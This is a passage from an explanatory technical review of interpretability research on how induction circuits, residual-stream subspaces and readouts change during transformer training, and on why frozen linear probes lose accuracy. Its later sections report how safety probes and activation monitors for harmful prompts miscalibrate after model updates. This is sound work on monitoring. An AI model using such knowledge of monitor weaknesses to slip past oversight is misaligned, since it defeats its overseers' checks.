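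The "keep" edit makes the keys of these heads depend only on what lies inside the 50-dimensional bridge, and the "remove" edit makes them depend only on what lies outside it. The test sequences repeated a random segment three times, and the researchers measured accuracy on the third copy. Keeping only the bridge lowered accuracy slightly, but removing it lowered accuracy severely. Results were similar in nine other models, where the bridge took up about 5% of the dimensions.

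The "keep" result is more informative than the removal result. Song and colleagues chose the 50 directions because the induction heads' keys depend on them most, so removing them would do damage no matter which component writes there. It was harder to predict that copying would survive the loss of the other 718. The evidence for a link to previous-token heads is the matching scores, which were much higher for pairs of previous-token and induction heads than for random pairs.

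Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found something even smaller on which induction depends. Wang scored every pair of components in a model by how strongly the directions that one writes in overlap with the directions that the other is sensitive to. For a writing matrix $W$ and a reading matrix $R$, the score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

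For randomly oriented matrices, $C^2$ averages $1/d$ in a stream of $d$ dimensions. Wang pooled the scores of all the heads and identified a two-dimensional subspace. Removing this subspace from the stream eliminated 82–96% of the induction ability in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Two dimensions are too few to distinguish tens of thousands of previous tokens, so they are very unlikely to carry all the previous-token information the circuit uses. More likely, they carry something that many heads need to work at all. Deletion experiments can't distinguish between these cases, because removing the information the circuit uses looks the same as removing something else the circuit needs.

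### Previous tokens and repetition in GPT-2

Song and colleagues had to choose the heads before looking for the subspace. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divided up the residual stream of GPT-2 Small without specifying any circuit. Their method rotates the stream, splits the rotated coordinates into blocks, and learns the rotation so that every vector has a close neighbour within each block. If a block encodes only the previous token, any two positions that follow the same token have similar vectors there. If it also encodes the topic, the positions must share both the previous token and the topic, so close neighbours are rarer. The method merges blocks that remain too dependent on each other.

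After the fifth layer, this gave 11 blocks. One 64-dimensional block encodes the previous token and almost nothing about the current one. For the "a" in "under a", for example, the nearest neighbours in this block were other positions just after "under".

Huang and Hahn confirmed this by intervening on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where GPT-2 uses some of its induction heads to predict "Mary". Swapping the first two names changes which token comes before each of the words right after them. Replacing only the 64-dimensional block at those words with its value from the swapped sentence lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by 3.60 logits. The block with the next largest effect lowered it by only 0.03.

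Another block of 64 dimensions encodes whether the current token has already occurred in the text, at least for less common tokens. Otherwise, it encodes the current token itself. Huang and Hahn suggest that the repetition signal may help activate later induction heads, but also that the block may contain two subspaces their method failed to separate. Two layers later, they found a block that sometimes encodes the token an induction head has just copied, which corresponds to the second head's output in the small model.

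These results come from a fully trained model, so they show where the information ends up but not how it got there. The method also requires the blocks to be perpendicular, so it has to split or mix any of the model's subspaces that overlap. The previous-token result is unlikely to be an artifact of this requirement, however, because a badly placed boundary would have spread the effect over several blocks.

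The separation may not matter for every induction circuit. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies a model whose first layer combines the current and previous states of a sequence into a representation of the pair. The paper suggests that this joint representation could be enough for the second layer, without separate matching against the first layer's output.

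### Addition, alignment and rotation

"New directions" can refer to quite different changes. A three-dimensional residual stream, for example, might represent the current token's identity along the first axis.

With addition, the current token is still represented along the first axis, and the previous token is now represented along the second. The vector at a position changes from $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(1, p, 0)$.

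With **alignment**, the previous-token head already writes along the second axis, but the later head's keys depend on the third. Training rotates one of these directions toward the other. If only the later head changes, the vectors entering it stay the same.

**Rotation** changes the direction that encodes information already in the stream. For example, the direction for the current token's identity might shift from $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. This can happen whether or not the model gains new information.

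The measurements respond to these changes differently:

| Change | Direction of the current token | Match between writing head and later head |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Same | Can stay the same |
| Alignment | Same | Improves |
| Rotation of one old direction | Different | Can stay the same |
| Rotation of the whole stream | Different | Same, because both heads turn together |

The weights trained by Muşat and colleagues are good evidence that training adds a copy of the embedding without replacing the original. The second layer's dominant block compares an original embedding $e_A$ at the final position with a copy $W_1 e_A$ at an earlier one, so the circuit requires both at once. GPT-2 also has separate blocks for the current and previous tokens.

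The directions $W_1 e$ exist from the first training step, so training produces a new signal along them rather than new directions. An untrained head already writes an average of the context along them, and a single token comes to dominate that average during training. The circuit still formed when Bietti and colleagues kept the first layer's output matrix at its random starting values.

Song and colleagues provide the best evidence of alignment, because they measured it throughout training. We can't tell from their scores which head changed. In Bietti and colleagues' model, only the later head can have changed, but in an ordinary model both can. Wang found that the most strongly matched pairs of components in Pythia appear within the first thousand steps, or about 2 billion tokens, although not all of these pairs belong to the induction circuit.

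These studies don't show whether the existing directions rotate, because none of them compares the direction of a token's own identity before and after the phase change. A rotation of the whole stream would also leave Wang's score and the subspace matching score unchanged. The theorem can't settle the question either, because its simplified model gives the original embeddings fixed coordinates that no head can write to. Addition and alignment have direct support, but rotation is possible and unproven. This matters for a frozen probe, which could still work after pure addition but not after a large rotation.

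### When the stream is too narrow

New vectors can be added to the residual stream with little interference only if it has enough dimensions. In the 2,048-dimensional model of Muşat and colleagues, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so adding a full-strength copy of the previous token barely changes the projection onto any one of the old token directions.

Song and colleagues' small model has 64 tokens and 64 dimensions. If its token embeddings are linearly independent, they already span the whole stream, so every copy that the first head writes must be a combination of old token directions. No linear map can then recover the current token's vector and remove all trace of the copy. A typical cosine between two directions here is 0.125, so adding a copy of equal length shifts the reading along an old direction by about an eighth of that length. Adding a subspace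 is therefore not clearly distinct from altering an old one, but the model can still work because the correct token's reading is usually much larger than errors of this size.

GPT-2 Small has a wider residual stream, but it also has far more heads writing to it. Each of its 144 heads can write in 64 dimensions, for a total of 9,216, which is twelve times the width of the stream. The 12 heads of a single layer could fill it. Some heads must therefore overlap unless most of them write in far fewer dimensions than they could.

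The vectors for different previous tokens can overlap somewhat with little harm, because each position has only one previous token. The vectors for "under" and "with" as previous tokens, for example, never need to be present at full strength at the same position. Huang and Hahn illustrated this with a toy network that had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature in each group active at a time. The network fit each group into five dimensions and kept the two groups perpendicular. A similar arrangement would explain how GPT-2 can represent 50,000 possible previous tokens in 64 dimensions with little effect on its representation of the current token.

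Most modern transformers rescale each vector to a standard length before a head uses it, so even perpendicular subspaces are not fully independent. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, point out that each rescaled component depends on the lengths of all the others. Suppose a vector consists of perpendicular token and position parts, each of length 1. Its total length is $\sqrt 2$, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves each part with a length of 0.71. If the previous-token head adds a third part of length 1, perpendicular to the other two, the total length becomes $\sqrt 3$ and rescaling leaves each part with a length of 0.58. The token and position signals that reach later heads are then 18% weaker, although their directions are unchanged.

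Later layers can easily compensate for a constant reduction by using larger weights. Variation across positions is harder to compensate for. Menary and colleagues show that subspaces stay fully independent only if the part in each subspace always has the same length and all the parts are perpendicular to each other. When they artificially varied the lengths by up to 10% in models trained to do addition, a head's attention switched to a different token in about 1% of cases.

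## Changes in how the residual stream is read

A model's output can change even if the information in its residual stream stays where it was, because later components may start to read that information differently. The simplest example is the readout, which has one row $w_v$ for each vocabulary token $v$. The logit of $v$ is the dot product of $w_v$ with the last residual vector $h$, also called the last hidden state.

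### The same vector, a different answer

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, split the change in a logit between two checkpoints into three terms:

$$\Delta \ell_v = h \cdot \Delta w_v + w_v \cdot \Delta h + \Delta w_v \cdot \Delta h$$

The term $h \cdot \Delta w_v$ is the change if only the readout had changed, and $w_v \cdot \Delta h$ is the change if only the hidden state had. The product $\Delta w_v \cdot \Delta h$ is the extra effect of both changing together.

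Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are", and its last hidden state $h$ is $(1, 0.2)$ after a plural subject and $(1, -0.2)$ after a singular one (the numbers are invented). The model picks "are" if $h \cdot d$ is positive and "is" if it is negative, where $d = w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ is the difference between the two words' rows in the readout. If $d$ is $(-0.3, 0)$, then $h \cdot d$ is −0.3 in both cases, so the model always picks "is" and is right half the time. If training changes only $d$, to $(-0.05, 1)$, then $h \cdot d$ becomes +0.15 for plural subjects and −0.25 for singular ones, so the model is always right. A linear probe that reads the second coordinate of $h$ would score 100% both before and after this change.

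An improvement can't always be credited to the hidden state $h$ or the readout direction $d$ alone. Suppose the second coordinate of $h$ for plural subjects also grows from 0.2 to 0.5 while the second coordinate of $d$ grows from 0 to 1. That coordinate's contribution to $h \cdot d$ then rises from 0 to 0.5. The change in $h$ alone would add nothing, the change in $d$ alone would add 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 comes from the product of the two changes.

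The same thing happens in real models. When the readout from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B's training is applied to the model's hidden state from that step after "The keys to the cabinet", "is" gets a higher logit than "are". When the readout from the end of training is applied to the same hidden state, "are" gets the higher logit.

### When the readout changes most

To follow the readout through training, He and colleagues described its rows with a dictionary, a large set of directions from which a few are enough to rebuild any one row. With a separate dictionary for every checkpoint, it would be hard to tell which directions correspond to each other. They therefore fitted a single dictionary to 32 checkpoints at once. After centring and scaling, it approximates the row of token $v$ at checkpoint $t$ by

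$$\hat w_v^{(t)} = b^{(t)} + \sum_f a_{v,f}^{(t)}\, D_f^{(t)}$$

Each feature $f$ has a separate direction $D_f^{(t)}$ at every checkpoint. Its coefficient $a_{v,f}^{(t)}$ is the same at all checkpoints, except those where the feature would contribute too little, where it is zero. A feature can therefore grow, shrink or rotate during training and still count as the same feature. The dictionaries for three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B captured 81–92% of the variance in the rows.

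He and colleagues then measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how much the features grew or shrank and how far they turned. They combined the six into a score that is high only when several kinds of change happen together. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training). Peaks this high were rare when they shifted each measurement in time independently, so that any overlap was accidental ($p$ = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest).

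The peak's location is fairly robust, since 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries gave the same window. But the window's width was fixed in advance, so its ends don't mark sharp boundaries. Simpler measures that use no dictionary put the largest movement slightly earlier, between steps 128 and 512. In OLMo-2-7B the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but that peak could easily be chance ($p$ = 0.12).

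The readout also becomes more organised in this period. He et al. trained probes on its rows to recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy rose from 50% at the start of training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000.

### Decodable before it affects the output

Subject number is a good test of whether the hidden state or the readout lags. He and colleagues trained probes to predict from the last hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural, and tested them on unseen nouns. They also measured how often the model gave the correct verb form a higher logit than the wrong one.

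| Model and prompts | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% |

At step 512, the hidden states encoded subject number almost perfectly, but the output was at chance or worse. In Pythia-6.9B, the output had improved by the next checkpoint, step 1,000, so the lag could have been anything up to about 500 steps. The lag was longer on sentences with a relative clause. Even at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B chose the right verb on only 75% of prompts like the last one in the table, although a probe scored 100%.

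A slow readout can't be the whole explanation. He and colleagues also decoded the step-512 states with readouts from other training checkpoints, and even the best one performed at chance. The direction that encoded number did not yet line up with the difference between the verb rows in any of these readouts, so the hidden states had to change too.

The lag doesn't occur on every task. When the model had to choose between "himself" and "herself", the probe and the output improved together. On other tasks, a probe did well before the model was trained, scoring 92% at picking the correct one of two names and 86% at picking the larger of two numbers. So an early gap between probe and output on those tasks is poor evidence that the model had learned something its output did not yet reflect. On the number task, the probe may have learned a value for each number from its token.

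### Swapping readouts

Decoding one checkpoint's hidden states with another checkpoint's readout isolates the term $h \cdot \Delta w_v$, because the hidden states stay fixed. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, He and colleagues found that the step-1,000 readout of Pythia-1B predicted the next token from step-256 states 1.50 nats better than the step-256 readout did. For step-512 states, the gain was 0.15 nats. For states from step 1,000 onward, the best readout for each language came from the same checkpoint or the next one.

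The gain of 1.50 nats comes almost entirely from languages that are rare in Pythia's training data. For English, which made up 2.3% of the test text, the best readout improved predictions from step-256 states by only 0.05 nats, and the step-1,000 readout made them 0.73 nats worse.

On subject-verb agreement, applying the final readout to step-1,000 hidden states raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. When He et al. used Procrustes alignment to rotate the final readout as close as possible to the step-1,000 readout, accuracy fell to 0.566. If the final readout were just the step-1,000 readout in rotated coordinates, it would have worked only after alignment, so its rows for the verbs must have pointed in a useful direction relative to the early hidden states even without rotation.

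The aligned readout did worse than both of the originals. The alignment finds the rotation that best fits all 50,304 rows, and the difference between two verb forms contributes very little to that fit. A rotation that fits well overall can therefore badly distort the one direction a task depends on. The gains in next-token prediction, which depends on the whole vocabulary, remained after the same alignment.

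Only a small part of the hidden state matters for agreement. He and colleagues found eight features that carry most of the final readout's preference for the right verb. Removing their directions from the step-1,000 hidden states took away at most 1% of each vector's length, but accuracy with the step-1,000 readout fell from 78% to 50%. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of whole vectors at two checkpoints.

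### Speeding up the readout

Swapping readouts shows what another readout could do with existing hidden states, but not what would happen if the readout learned at a different speed. To test this, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models on the same 10 billion tokens, changing only the readout's learning rate.

| Readout learning rate | Median step at which features peak | Output catches up with probe by | Loss at step 128, relative to normal | Final loss |
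|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × normal | 128 | Step 2,048 | +0.88 nats | 3.41 |
| Normal | 64 | Step 1,024 | 0 | 3.38 |
| 4 × normal | 32 | Step 1,024 | −1.20 nats | 3.37 |

A faster readout developed earlier and greatly lowered the early loss, but it made almost no difference to the final loss. In the slow run, the step-512 readout predicted the next token from step-256 states 0.91 nats better than the model's own readout. In the fast run, every checkpoint predicted best with its own readout.

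This is better evidence than timing alone that the readout's learning rate affects when information reaches the output, but it comes from only one training run per model. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. The probe read how common the next token was, a much cruder property than subject number. Changing the readout's learning rate also changes the gradients that reach the rest of the network, so the hidden states differed across runs.

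### Why the overlap with induction is weak evidence

The readout of the Pythia models changes most between about 1.1 and 3.4 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the phase change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that induction heads usually emerge soon after 2 billion tokens in Pythia models of several sizes. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives an estimate of about 0.8 billion tokens for when these heads start to form, based on Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

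A change in the readout could plausibly cause induction heads to form, or the reverse. An induction head is useful only if the readout turns the head's output into a higher logit for the copied token. In the theory of Muşat and colleagues, the output part of the circuit forms first and makes the rest worth learning. Conversely, once an induction head makes accurate predictions, it changes the gradients that train the readout.

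But much else changes in the same period. The Pythia models' learning-rate warmup ends at step 1,430, inside the window, though it may not matter much, since halving its length in the 31-million-parameter model did not change when the readout's features peaked. In Pythia-1B, Xu found no attention sinks at step 512 but 14 among its 128 heads at step 3,000. Almost any two things a model learns early will overlap in time, especially when the public checkpoints nearest the window are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000.

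A one-layer model would make a good control, because it has a readout but can't easily form induction heads. If its readout reorganised at the usual time, induction heads could not be necessary for the reorganisation. Another test would be to train models with different readout learning rates. If induction heads formed at the same step in all of them, the speed of the readout would not determine when they form. He and colleagues did not run these tests, and they don't argue that either event causes the other.

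However, the changing readout makes induction heads harder to measure. Olsson and colleagues' copying test passes a head's output through the readout, so the head's copying score can rise even if the head hasn't changed. Some of the head scores that Tigges and colleagues used have the same problem, according to He and colleagues. Prefix-matching scores avoid it because they depend only on attention.

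### Heads as readers

What attention heads read from the residual stream also changes during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a case in Pythia-1B. Early in training, a head in layer 15 carries most of the information about subject number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Later, a head in layer 13 carries most of it. Over the same period, the neurons involved in agreement go from feeding mainly the layer-15 head to feeding both heads. Part of this change may come from comparing different neurons, since the 32 most important neurons at each position were chosen again at every checkpoint.

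A change in how a model uses a vector can reverse the vector's effect on the output. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences like those Huang and Hahn used, where "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". At step 2,000, Pythia-160M gave the correct name the higher logit on 31.7% of prompts, below the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy later rose to near 100%. The 410M and 1B models went through similar dips, as did nine other 160M models with different random seeds, starting weights or data order. Meanwhile, the loss on ordinary text kept falling.

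The dip concerns only the ranking of the two names. At step 2,000, the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts neither was the most likely next token.

Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual vectors at one position in layers 3 to 5 and measured how this changed the logit difference (the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's). Without replacement, the difference was −0.75 at step 2,000 and +3.79 at the end of training.

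| Position and replacement | Change at step 2,000 | Change at end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John", vector from a sentence with another name there | +0.95 | −4.12 |
| Second "John", random vector of the same length | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| First "John", random vector | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| "Mary", random vector | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| Token after the first "John", random vector | −0.82 | −4.45 |

Disrupting the vector at the second "John" helps the model at step 2,000 but badly hurts it at the end of training. Random vectors have as strong an effect as vectors from another sentence, so the effect comes from destroying the original information rather than introducing a different name. The effect doesn't change sign at any other position.

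This experiment replaces the entire vector, which also changed between the two checkpoints, so it can't show by itself that the same direction acquired a new effect. Explaining the reversal requires knowing which heads use the information.

### Heads that copy names

At step 2,000, Dahiya and Blondin found 21 heads in Pythia-160M that pushed the model toward the repeated name. Replacing these heads' output at the last position with an average from sentences where no name repeats improved the logit difference by 0.80. In a separate comparison, none of 200 sets of similar heads had an effect nearly as large. They then replaced only the value vectors that the 21 heads read at the first "John" with those for another name. The logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and the other name's rose by 2.3, which is good evidence that the heads copy the identity of the name they read there.

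Dahiya and Blondin did not test these 21 heads for prefix matching, so it is unclear whether they are induction heads. The last token in the example is "to", which occurred earlier in "went to the store", so the induction rule would predict "the", not "John". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists three induction heads in the circuit that the fully trained Pythia-160M uses for this task, and two of them are among the 21. But a head can change its role during training, so these two may not have been induction heads at step 2,000.

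Models may learn copying first because it is often correct. Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny models on sequences of three symbols. In 90–98% of the sequences, the correct answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first, and the correct answer was the middle symbol. In all ten runs, accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance after training began. In nine runs, disrupting the repeated symbol raised accuracy at first and lowered it later. A common rule with a rare exception is therefore enough to produce this pattern, although Pythia may have learned copying first for other reasons.

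### Repetition the model encodes but does not yet use

To avoid the repeated name, the model must detect which name occurred twice. *Detection Without Suppression*, an ICML 2026 poster, reports that a linear probe at the second mention detected the repetition with 99% accuracy while Pythia-160M was choosing the right name only 41% of the time. But a probe on a randomly initialised model scored about 89%. Untrained heads mix earlier tokens into each vector, which probably leaves a detectable trace when a name repeats. Training therefore added only about 10 percentage points, so most of the probe's accuracy is not evidence of learning.

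The poster is probably an earlier version of the work by Dahiya and Blondin, not an independent replication. They cite their own workshop paper from the same conference, and the poster reports nearly the same reversal, from +0.94 to −4.13. The match is not exact, since the title they cite is similar but not identical and the accuracy during the dip is 41% instead of 31.7%.

The probe's direction also did not cause the wrong answers. When Dahiya and Blondin subtracted this direction, which separated repeated from unrepeated names, accuracy at step 2,000 fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%. Removing random directions made little difference. So this direction, or something close to it, already helped the model somewhat to answer correctly, while its overall preference was still wrong.

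At this stage, the model mainly lacked a way to suppress the repeated name. In the fully trained Pythia-160M, head 9 in layer 8 has the largest suppressing effect. From the last position, it attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John". Its attention to that position rose from 0.9% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000. The readout can't explain this rise, because attention doesn't depend on the readout. Tigges and colleagues likewise found that heads that suppress repeated tokens emerge in Pythia models after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, or roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000.

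Dahiya and Blondin then copied this head's final weights into the model at step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, 35% of the way to its final value, and accuracy rose to 69%. The same procedure closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. Copying the final weights of eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11%. Multiplying the immature head's output by 16 still left accuracy at 36%, so the head had to learn a different computation, not just a stronger version of the old one.

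The transplant is also evidence that some directions in the residual stream change little between steps 2,000 and 143,000. The mature head had learned to read the stream at step 143,000 yet worked at step 2,000, which was possible only if the directions it reads and writes already had roughly the right meaning. A large rotation of the whole stream between those steps would have made its weights useless. In the 160M and 410M models, however, induction heads had probably begun to form before step 2,000, so the transplant doesn't test whether directions keep their meaning through the phase change itself.

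## How a probe fitted before the transition can fail

A frozen probe can lose accuracy during the phase change even if the direction it reads stays the same, so a drop in accuracy is not enough to show that the direction changed.

The probe computes a score $s = w \cdot h + b$ from the residual vector $h$ and answers "yes" when the score is positive. Changes to $h$ perpendicular to $w$ have no effect. Let $\mu_+$ be the average vector at positions with the property, $\mu_-$ the average at positions without it, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the noise around each average. The probe's performance depends on the distance between the two average scores, in standard deviations of the score:

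$$d' = \frac{w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

If the noise is Gaussian, the classes are equally common, and the threshold lies halfway between the average scores, the accuracy is $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The AUC is the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it. It equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$ and doesn't depend on $b$.

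### Four kinds of change

Suppose that before the transition $d'$ is 4, the noise is equal in all directions, and $w$ points along the class difference $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. Four quite different changes can then lower accuracy by about the same amount:

| Change | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, best threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| Both classes shift by 2 standard deviations along $w$ | 0.750 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
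| All vectors shrink by 18% | 0.711 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| The class difference turns to a cosine of 0.3 with $w$ | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.802 |
| New noise along $w$, three times as large as the old | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.814 |

(The third row assumes average values of $w \cdot h$ of 8 and 12 and a threshold of 10. Layer normalisation caused an 18% reduction in the earlier example.)

A shift common to both classes, or a change of scale, moves the scores relative to the threshold without changing their order. *proxymate* (2026) proves that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the AUC unchanged, because the function preserves the order of every pair and the AUC depends only on that order. Choosing a new threshold corrects this kind of failure.

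When the threshold is strict, updating the model can greatly increase a probe's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe for harmful prompts to flag 1% of harmless ones. When they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version, the probe flagged 15% of harmless prompts, although its AUC fell by only 0.006. They then tried to reproduce such changes by adjusting the old scores of harmless prompts. Shifting the scores gave a false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 of the new one in 27% of the 120 cases where the rate had clearly moved. Also rescaling the scores to match their new spread raised this to 86%.

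A new threshold helps much less if the class difference shrinks while the noise stays the same. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) found that, in constructed data, resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift but only 17–37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal.

### The rotation case

If the class difference keeps its length but turns by an angle $\theta$ away from $w$, the separation along the old probe becomes

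$$d'_{\text{frozen}} = 4\cos\theta$$

With a cosine of 0.3, the separation along the frozen probe's direction is 1.2, which gives an accuracy of $\Phi(0.6) = 0.726$ and an AUC of $\Phi(1.2/\sqrt2)$, or about 0.80. A refitted probe would still have an accuracy of 0.977, because the information is still present along a different direction. The frozen probe is much less accurate than before, but still much better than a random direction in 256 dimensions, which would typically give an accuracy within 5 points of chance.

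How far a probe's accuracy falls at a given cosine depends on the original separation. At a cosine of 0.3, accuracy falls from 84% to 62% if the original separation was 2, but is still 93% if it was 10.

The cosine between the old and new class differences can be low even when the frozen probe performs as well as before. Suppose training keeps the old class difference and adds a second component that carries the same information, has the same length and is perpendicular to $w$. The cosine is then 0.71, but the frozen probe's scores don't change. The formula $4\cos\theta$ gives the wrong answer here because the class difference has grown longer.

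Real noise isn't equal in all directions either. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models with versions trained on a stronger model's reasoning. In the trained versions, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. If noise were equal in all directions, the old probe would keep 82–86% of the separation a new probe would achieve, but it kept 88–98%. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probe ignores.

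### New variance along the probe

The class averages can stay where they are while a new component writes something unrelated along $w$. If the new noise has standard deviation $\tau$, in units of the old noise, then

$$d'_{\text{frozen}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}$$

With $\tau = 3$, the separation falls to 1.26, almost the same as in the rotation example. Refitting may help, but only if the classes also differ along other directions, because a new probe can then rely less on the noisy one. In this example the classes differ only along the noisy direction, so the refitted probe does no better than the frozen one.

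The new noise may affect only one class. An induction head, for instance, writes a copied token where the current token is a repeat and almost nothing elsewhere. For scores with different spreads $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$, *When Less is More* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-written text, gives the formula

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_+ - m_-}{\sqrt{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2}}\right)$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average scores. If the noise with $\tau = 3$ reaches only the positive class, the AUC is 0.89 instead of 0.81.

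### What the circuit predicts

The predictions below for a frozen probe are inferred from how the induction circuit works, not measured. They apply to a two-layer attention-only model tested on random tokens, and they assume that training only adds vectors to the residual stream and leaves the old directions in place.

| Property | Before the first layer | Between the layers | After the second layer |
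|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | Both probes stay accurate | Both stay accurate | Frozen probe may make new errors on repeated tokens |
| Previous token | Both at chance | Refitted probe improves sharply; frozen probe stays at chance or improves | Same as between the layers |
| Token has occurred before | Both at chance | Both near chance | Refitted probe improves sharply; frozen probe stays near chance |

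Before the first layer, a frozen probe for the current token can fail only if the embeddings have changed, because no head has written anything yet. A large drop in accuracy there would refute the assumption that old directions stay in place. Between the layers, the first head used to write an average of many tokens and now writes a single one. An average of 50 independent tokens has a fiftieth of the variance of one token, so the head's contribution now varies far more. In 256 dimensions, a copied vector as long as the class difference typically adds noise of about 0.25 along $w$, which lowers accuracy only from 0.977 to 0.974. In 64 dimensions, accuracy would fall to about 0.963.

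The induction head adds a copy of the predicted token to the second layer's output. In models that use the same matrix for embedding and readout, such as GPT-2, the head has to write partly along the embedding of "D" to raise the logit of "D". A frozen probe for "the current token is D" could therefore give a false alarm at the second "Mrs", where induction works. The head also passes on a redundant copy of the current token, which could lower the cosine between old and new class differences without harming the frozen probe.

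No probe can read the previous token before the first layer, because no head has moved that information yet. Between the layers, the result for a probe fitted before the transition depends on how the first-layer head behaves at that stage. If the head attends equally to every position, its output is the same whether "Mrs" came one step back or ten, and the probe learns an arbitrary direction. If the head already slightly favours the previous token, the probe can find the right direction, though the signal is weak. The frozen probe would then get better during the phase change, provided that the head's output-value circuit changes little.

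The negative examples should also contain "Mrs", but somewhere before the previous position. Otherwise a probe could score well by detecting "Mrs" anywhere in the text, which is possible even with uniform attention.

The minimal circuit does not have to represent whether the current token has occurred before in the first layer's output. A linear probe on that output only adds up contributions from separate tokens, and on balanced random sequences no such sum shows whether two of them match. When the current token is a repeat, the circuit's second head attends to the token it copies. Otherwise, it attends to the first token of the text. Its output therefore differs between the two cases, and a new probe can use the difference to detect repeats.

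A duplicate-token head in the first layer would make repetition readable earlier. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such a head, which mainly writes a "duplicate token" signal. If the circuit uses this design, the previous token might not become easier to read between the layers.

### A fair test

Testing these predictions requires one checkpoint shortly before the transition, after any collapse on the plateau has faded, and one shortly after it. The researcher fits a probe at each checkpoint, then tests both probes on the later checkpoint's activations for the same new texts. The earlier probe must stay frozen, including its threshold and the means and standard deviations used to standardise its inputs. Re-estimating these would hide some shifts and changes of scale by correcting them. It can also introduce an error if the mix of classes differs from the one used in training.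 When Shire and Kim took a probe trained on balanced classes and re-estimated them on prompts that were 99% harmless, the false-positive rate rose to between 5 and 24 times its target.

You can distinguish most of the cases by measuring the frozen probe's accuracy with the old threshold, its accuracy with a new threshold, and its AUC. Refitting the probe then shows whether the information is still there. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, compared frozen and retrained probes after fine-tuning and found that retraining recovered most of the lost performance. But in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), both probes got worse after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted probe's fell to 0.792. Rotation could explain the gap between them, but so could a shift or new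 noise.

A high score for a refitted probe doesn't by itself show that training created the information. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated networks whose inputs depended on two hidden variables. A linear map recovered both variables almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. The test therefore needs a baseline from probes fitted at initialisation. It also helps to predict the vectors from the property and measure how much of their variance it explains. In wider simulated networks, the two variables explained about 20% of the variance without training and 99% after training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

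A probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance on new texts. A higher score suggests that the training and test examples overlap.

**A noise ceiling for the cosine.** Two probes fitted at the *same* checkpoint, on separate halves of the data, don't point in exactly the same direction. For directions computed as the difference between class averages, Varshney gives the expected cosine between the two halves as

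$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

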